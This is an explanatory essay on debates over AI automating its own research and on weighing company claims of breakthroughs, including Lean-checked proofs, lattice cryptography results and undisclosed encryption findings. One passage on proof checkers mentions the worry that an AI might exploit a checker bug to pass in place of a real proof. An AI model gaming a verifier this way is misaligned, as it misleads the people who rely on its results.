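Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, in August and September 2025. They asked the researchers what they expected and what would make them reconsider. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

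Many interviewees were sceptical about how far AI self-improvement would go. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews, although only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Eleven discussed computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. One researcher at a leading company objected to treating self-improvement as something that would suddenly start working one day, because it already seemed to be happening gradually.

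People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through small improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A former researcher at one of the companies attributed the difference to insiders having seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics answered that companies need to impress investors, and some participants noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. The sample was small and not random, so the split is better evidence of how people form their views than of who is right.

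Their suggested milestones vary in how much they would reveal about claim 3.

| Suggested milestone | What it would show |
|---|---|
| AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours. | AI can do long pieces of research work. |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of code without an error. | AI can build research tools. |
| AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided. | AI can complete a small round of improvement. |
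| AI invents a new method of later-stage training that works on a model with 30 billion parameters. | AI can contribute important ideas. |
| AI gets better at judging research ideas in fields it wasn't trained on. | AI can choose what to work on. |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive. | AI speeds up research. |

Most of these test whether AI can do research. The last measures speed, but none shows whether the speed keeps rising. Reaching all six would make claim 3 much more plausible, but progress could still settle at a faster but steady pace.

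One researcher gave a rough date for the first milestone. He assumed that the time horizon would keep doubling every four months and reach 40 hours after about five more doublings. That would take about 20 months from the time of the interviews, until about May 2027. Anyone will be able to check this prediction if METR can measure horizons that long by then. Measurements from inside companies may be harder to get, since 17 of the 25 people interviewed expected that companies or governments would keep more of their most capable research systems to themselves.

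### The argument from sixty years without an explosion

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi argued that observers already had enough evidence to be sceptical. He wrote that no AI had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement, that experiments aimed at this had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles, and that people had conceived every major advance in AI design since 2023. He added that companies were spending ever more on research, whereas the human effort behind each improvement should fall if AI were taking over the work.

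His central observation was fair when he made it, and it is still defensible because it includes the word "autonomous". At Anthropic, AI completes a minority of the research with little supervision, and people still set the direction. But claim 3 doesn't say that AI had to start improving itself without help before 2026. Someone who expects acceleration only after AI can do most of the research would also have expected decades without acceleration, so those decades are weak evidence against the claim, and the years from 2026 onwards are a better test.

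El Louadi's argument relies heavily on two charts, and neither shows what he says it does. The first shows loss falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. He calculated these losses from the growth of computing power, using a known formula, rather than plotting measured ones. The line would therefore have looked exactly the same if AI had found better methods and made progress faster than computing power alone could explain. OpenAI's measured losses did bend sharply downwards about three months after the date on his paper.

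The second chart compares rising research budgets with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Budgets rose from $52 billion to $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the gain in the best score fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that the gains had to shrink because scores were nearing the highest the test allows. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. GPT-4 had already reached 86.4% by 2023, which left room for only about 7 more points, however much spending grew.

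*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, makes a more careful version of El Louadi's point. It distinguishes an AI system from the "improver", the process that improves it. A company could use the same improver repeatedly and get a better AI each time without the improver getting better. Self-improvement becomes recursive only when the improver also improves, so a series of increasingly capable models is not enough to demonstrate recursive self-improvement.

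This distinction suggests an experiment in which last year's model and this year's model each try to improve the same small AI, with the same chips, the same time and no human help. If this year's model produces a larger gain, the ability to make improvements has grown. Repeating the comparison every year would show whether that ability keeps growing and by how much. The small AI needs to be the same each time. Otherwise the newer model would face a harder task, because the easiest improvements would already have been made.

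### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a single measure for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about each next piece of text, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. The loss figures that OpenAI released are the logarithm of perplexity.

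Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody will cross until people can better understand and monitor AI. Judging from recent progress, he expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He gives a specific threshold, which most such claims lack, but his prediction would be easier to test if he had also said what would count as transformative.

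The first practical problem is comparing models from different companies. Models read text as tokens, which may be words or parts of words, and each company divides text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their perplexity per token is lower. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, and the second seems much better. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove that distortion, but the companies would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

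Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But he objected to basing a limit on loss because it does not measure the effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for solving problems, writing code and many other tasks. A limit on loss would therefore miss a lot of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

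*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress loss doesn't measure. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity, newer ones scored higher on Epoch AI's index. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning once the limit applied.

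Kaplan's objection applies equally to using perplexity as evidence about claim 3. If the loss of OpenAI's language models stopped falling tomorrow, the models could still improve through reinforcement learning, so a plateau wouldn't refute an intelligence explosion. If loss falls even faster next year, the cause may be a larger supply of chips.

Perplexity would be more informative if companies also published how much computing power they used to train each model. Outsiders could then calculate how much less a new model needed to reach an older one's loss, which would distinguish gains from better methods from those due to more chips. This would still measure training efficiency, whereas Tadepalli's condition is mainly about the cost of running AI researchers. To measure that, a company would have to give each new model the same set of research tasks and report how much computing power the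 model used to complete them.

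## How can a claim of an unprecedented gain be checked when it is made?

Companies decide which measurements of their AI to publish and when, so the public usually learns of a large gain from an announcement. Between September and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced several results that nobody had achieved before. Outsiders could check one of them within a day but still can't check others at all.

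### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In terms of probability, a claim that was very improbable beforehand requires evidence that would be far more probable if the claim were true than if it were false. The table shows how high the ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, must be before a reader can be 95% sure of the claim.

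| Probability before the evidence | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19 |
| 10% | 171 |
| 1% | about 1,900 |
| 0.1% | about 19,000 |

Evidence this strong can look ordinary. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number of a lottery with ten million tickets. That number had one chance in ten million of winning, yet readers rightly believe the report. If the paper prints a wrong number 1% of the time, and every wrong number is equally likely, it had about one chance in a billion of printing this number by mistake. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 990 million, which is enough to make the reader 99% sure that the printed number won.

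A company's announcement is much weaker evidence because a company that exaggerates or fools itself will usually end up claiming something impressive, while a careless printer is as likely to print one wrong number as another. Suppose a company announces a breakthrough 90% of the time when it has one and 3% of the time when it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 30. A reader who thought the claim had a 0.1% probability of being true before the announcement should now give it 3%, while one who started at 10% should give it 77%.

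### When records fall every few months

Every record-breaking result is unprecedented when it happens, and in mathematics AI now breaks records every few months. The lack of a precedent is therefore a weak reason to give a claim a very low starting probability, though people often do so.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for moving fluids (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). In October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 other open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. Three days later, both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation. The next day, OpenAI published a proof that the fastest way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers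 takes about *n*^(9/4) steps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote about this proof in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), had not expected a result of that kind to be much easier than the most famous problem in his field.

A reader judging these announcements would have done better to start from how often similar attempts succeed. Dismissing each one as unprecedented would have been wrong again and again. Lance Fortnow, another computer scientist, notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems the company gave it for the October release. A reader who hears that a company has tried its model on a particular major problem might therefore initially put the chance of success a little below 10%. To reach 95%, they would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 200 rather than 19,000.

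The higher starting probability applies only to similar claims. A run of successes at proving theorems does little to raise the probability that AI has cured a disease or can improve itself without help. Frequent successes also make false rumours more believable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports rumours in late November that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

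The experts were less excited, though they disagreed about how near a solution was. Fortnow wrote that it "remains far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought it might come the next day or in a year. Yet the VP ≠ VNP proofs raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. A rumour deserved even less weight, because people would probably have spread it that week whether or not it was true.

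### Proofs that anyone can check

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains what the two companies proved. A table of four numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, has the determinant *ad* − *bc* and the permanent *ad* + *bc*. Both formulas grow quickly with the size of the table, and for a table with 20 rows each contains about 2.4 billion billion products. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications. The proofs confirm this by showing that the number of operations needed for the permanent eventually exceeds any fixed power of the number of rows.

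Readers don't have to trust either company to believe this. Both proofs have a version in Lean, a language in which authors spell out every step so that a small program, the kernel, can check that it follows from the definitions and axioms. Aaronson considers this a much stricter test than mathematics journals apply. Human reviewers also rely on trust more than outsiders may realise. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up trying to fully understand the original proof of a landmark theorem in his own field, even after hearing its authors explain it.

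*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four conditions for accepting a Lean proof. The formal statement must be correct, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, but volunteers confirmed all four conditions within about a day.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product. Dozens of other people also compiled the same code successfully, so nobody has to rely on him alone, which would be a problem given the tool he used.

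Proof checkers can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in these bugs in 2026, when AI had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one try this unless someone asked it to. Running several checkers written by different programmers is a good defence. If each of three checkers accepts a false proof one time in a thousand, and their bugs are unrelated, all three will accept it one time in a billion.

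A mistake in the formal statement is more dangerous because no checker can catch it. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem becomes trivial, and the checkers will correctly accept its proof. If false claims get through this way one time in 500, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 500, however many checkers people run. Experts therefore have to read the definitions. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had done so in advance, because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

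Readers also need to know which claims the formal statement covers. In papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres. These can be matched continuously, point for point, with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but no such match is smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover. The lead paper uses a different argument from the Lean proof, so mathematicians still have to check it.

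*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rightly began by checking whether the formal statement matches the conjecture and adds no hidden assumptions.

### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a theorem is true but not how anyone found it. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that an internal version of Claude discovered the proof, wrote the paper and produced the Lean code, and that staff helped with the presentation. Running the code cannot confirm that division of labour.

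Hours before OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress that he and Alpöge had made on related problems, using an approach that two other mathematicians had begun. The Lean files can't show how much the work of any of these people or models drew on that of the others.

Researchers who use a model can give more convincing testimony than its developer about how much humans helped. In November, three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Researchers usually benefit from claiming ideas as their own, so these three had less reason than OpenAI to exaggerate the model's part.

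The Riemann proof shows that a correct theorem can come with a false statement about the work behind it. Alpöge released only Lean code and said that a written paper would have run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called the figure a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages. Anyone who had used the first figure to estimate how much work the AI did would have been misled.

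Failed attempts also matter, because reporting only the successes can make a model look more capable than it is, even if every theorem it proved is true. OpenAI's 372 solved problems imply more than 3,700 attempts, and a reader who saw only the solutions might think the model could solve almost any problem.

A proof also doesn't show how much computing it took to find. An hour on one computer and a month in a data centre could produce the same proof, but the difference matters for claim 3, that superintelligence will come through self-sustaining acceleration. Machine researchers that are cheap to run could speed up the whole field, while very expensive ones might be worth using on only a few problems.

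Success in mathematics also does not show that a system is equally good at work a computer can't grade, such as choosing a research direction or running a company.

### Attacks that experts can review

If the discoverers of an attack on encryption publish their method, outsiders can check it too, but they need experts to judge how much it matters. On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids with very many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because they expect it to withstand quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

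Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with several members of a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which the panel published the same day, concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computing and are already impractical.

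An algorithm can be a theoretical breakthrough and still be useless in practice, because the formula for how its running time grows may omit constants that determine whether it is practical to run. Here the number of operations is roughly *n*^(*c* log *n*), where *n* measures the size of each component of the system and *c* is an unspecified constant. The standards use *n* = 256, so with logarithms to base 2, the attack takes roughly 2^(64*c*) operations. That is 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, if *c* is 1, but 2^1024 if *c* is 16. The standards also gain security by adding components rather than enlarging each one, so the attack's growing advantage at larger *n* doesn't apply to them.

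The announcement therefore supported a strong claim about AI's mathematical ability, but only a weak one about the safety of encryption. Anthropic made the same distinction. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) reports that the company saw no practical consequences for existing systems, but had less long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use. Readers can't judge the panel of 21 experts by its record because it is new, but they don't have to rely on it completely. Anthropic published the algorithm, so other cryptographers can redo the estimate.

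Anthropic also said it had found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. Outsiders can't check a failed search in the same way as a successful one. Finding nothing halves the odds that there is a flaw if the search would find an existing flaw half the time, but hardly changes them if it would find one only 1% of the time. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

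### Findings that outsiders cannot see

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected systems, describe their methods or give exact dates. They had good reason to withhold details that could help attackers, but outsiders therefore have to judge the credibility of those reporting the discoveries instead of the work itself.

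*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". This is some official confirmation, but the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so the British and American confirmations are not fully independent. Whitehouse also used the discovery to insist that organisations meet the agency's existing deadlines for new encryption, which he would have wanted anyway.

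Some invented figures show why independence matters. Suppose a reader initially gives the claim a 5% probability. If the companies' statement has a likelihood ratio of 5, the probability rises to 21%. An American confirmation with a ratio of 20 raises it to 84%. If British experts then checked the mathematics themselves, their confirmation might have a ratio of 10 and raise the probability to 98%. If they only repeated what American officials had told them, the ratio would be close to 1, and the probability would stay near 84%.

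A company's acting on its claim is also evidence for it, if the action takes a lot of work. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to new encryption over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. A company that was bluffing would be less likely to spend so much engineering time on the move. However, both companies needed to make the change eventually, so doing it early adds less work than it seems to.

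The British agency has kept its own deadline of the end of 2030 for organisations to move their highest-priority systems, and it doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. These responses are more consistent with a real but hard-to-exploit weakness than with an imminent collapse of online security. The fall in Bitcoin's price that week provides little further evidence, because most investors had seen only the same vague statements as everyone else.

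The evidence that the encryption has a weakness is also stronger than the evidence that AI found it. Officials confirmed that a weakness exists, but the companies didn't explain how much of the work the models did. A model that found it unaided would be much more impressive than one that helped an expert with the algebra.

Companies could make secret findings easier to check without publishing the method. If an attack is practical, an independent group could create new keys and ask the company to recover the secrets. This wouldn't work for a weakness that isn't yet practical to exploit, but the company could still write down its findings and publish a hash of the document. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once the document was safe to release, anyone could confirm that the company had written it before the hash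 appeared.

### Claims about general ability and research speed

Outsiders are least able to check a company's claim that its new model is far more capable in general, or that AI has doubled the speed of its research. No single theorem or algorithm can settle such a claim, so the company has to choose what evidence to report.

That choice can create an apparent breakthrough. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, but luck gives it a 5% chance of a striking gain on any one test. If the company runs 20 independent tests, there is a 64% chance of at least one striking gain (1 − 0.95^20). The company can report that result accurately and leave out the rest. A proof remains valid even if the model found it by luck, but a lucky score may not reappear when someone repeats the test. Companies can avoid this problem by listing their tests in advance and publishing every result.

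Leaked questions also inflate scores. If a model has seen the answers to 30% of a test and can solve 40% of the remaining questions, it scores 58%. An outside tester can detect this by writing new questions of similar difficulty and keeping them private. The setup can matter as much as the questions, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A claim about a model's progress should rest on a comparison of old and new models on the same setup, with similar amounts of computing power and human help.

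Companies have a motive to announce good news even when the evidence is weak, because it attracts customers and investors. Google DeepMind's October finding that AI had not significantly sped up its progress runs against that motive, so it deserves more weight, although a company might also want to report such a finding to reassure regulators.

Independent evaluators such as METR can correct some of these problems, but they usually have only days or weeks, and they depend on the company for access. AI's effect on research speed is especially difficult to measure because evaluators can't watch the same company work through the same year without AI. They have to use records, staff opinions and smaller experiments to estimate what would have happened, so even complete access would leave room for disagreement.

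It is often better to ask for specific results that would be very improbable if the claim were false. Suppose a company says its model can solve half of all open mathematics problems of a certain difficulty, when earlier models solved 10%. Once the company had finished training the model, an outside group could choose 20 of these problems at random and count how many the model solved with machine-checked proofs. If the model solved ten, the likelihood ratio in favour of a 50% success rate over a 10% one would be about 27,000. That could raise the probability that the claim is true from 0.1% to 96%.

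The test would be worthless if the company chose the problems after seeing the answers. A model with a 10% success rate would solve about 20 problems out of 200, and the company could present those 20 as a perfect score. Even with random selection, the result would apply only to mathematics. Testing a claim of superintelligence would require similar trials in many fields, including those where people have to judge the answers.

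### A checklist for announcements

- **What exactly is new?** A new attack on lattice problems is not the same as a break in the encryption people use.
- **How often do similar attempts succeed?** This is a better starting point than whether the result is unprecedented.
- **Can people check it without the company's permission?** If so, find out whether anyone has, and whether they tested the same claim as the headline.
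- **What did it take?** Ask about failed attempts, computing costs and human help.
- **Are the confirmations independent?** Two agencies may be relying on the same classified briefing.
- **Who would lose if the claim were false?** Costly action and inconvenient admissions count for more than praise for one's own product.
- **What should happen next, and by when?** Anthropic and OpenAI have said that they will finish changing their encryption by the middle of 2027, so people can check whether they did.
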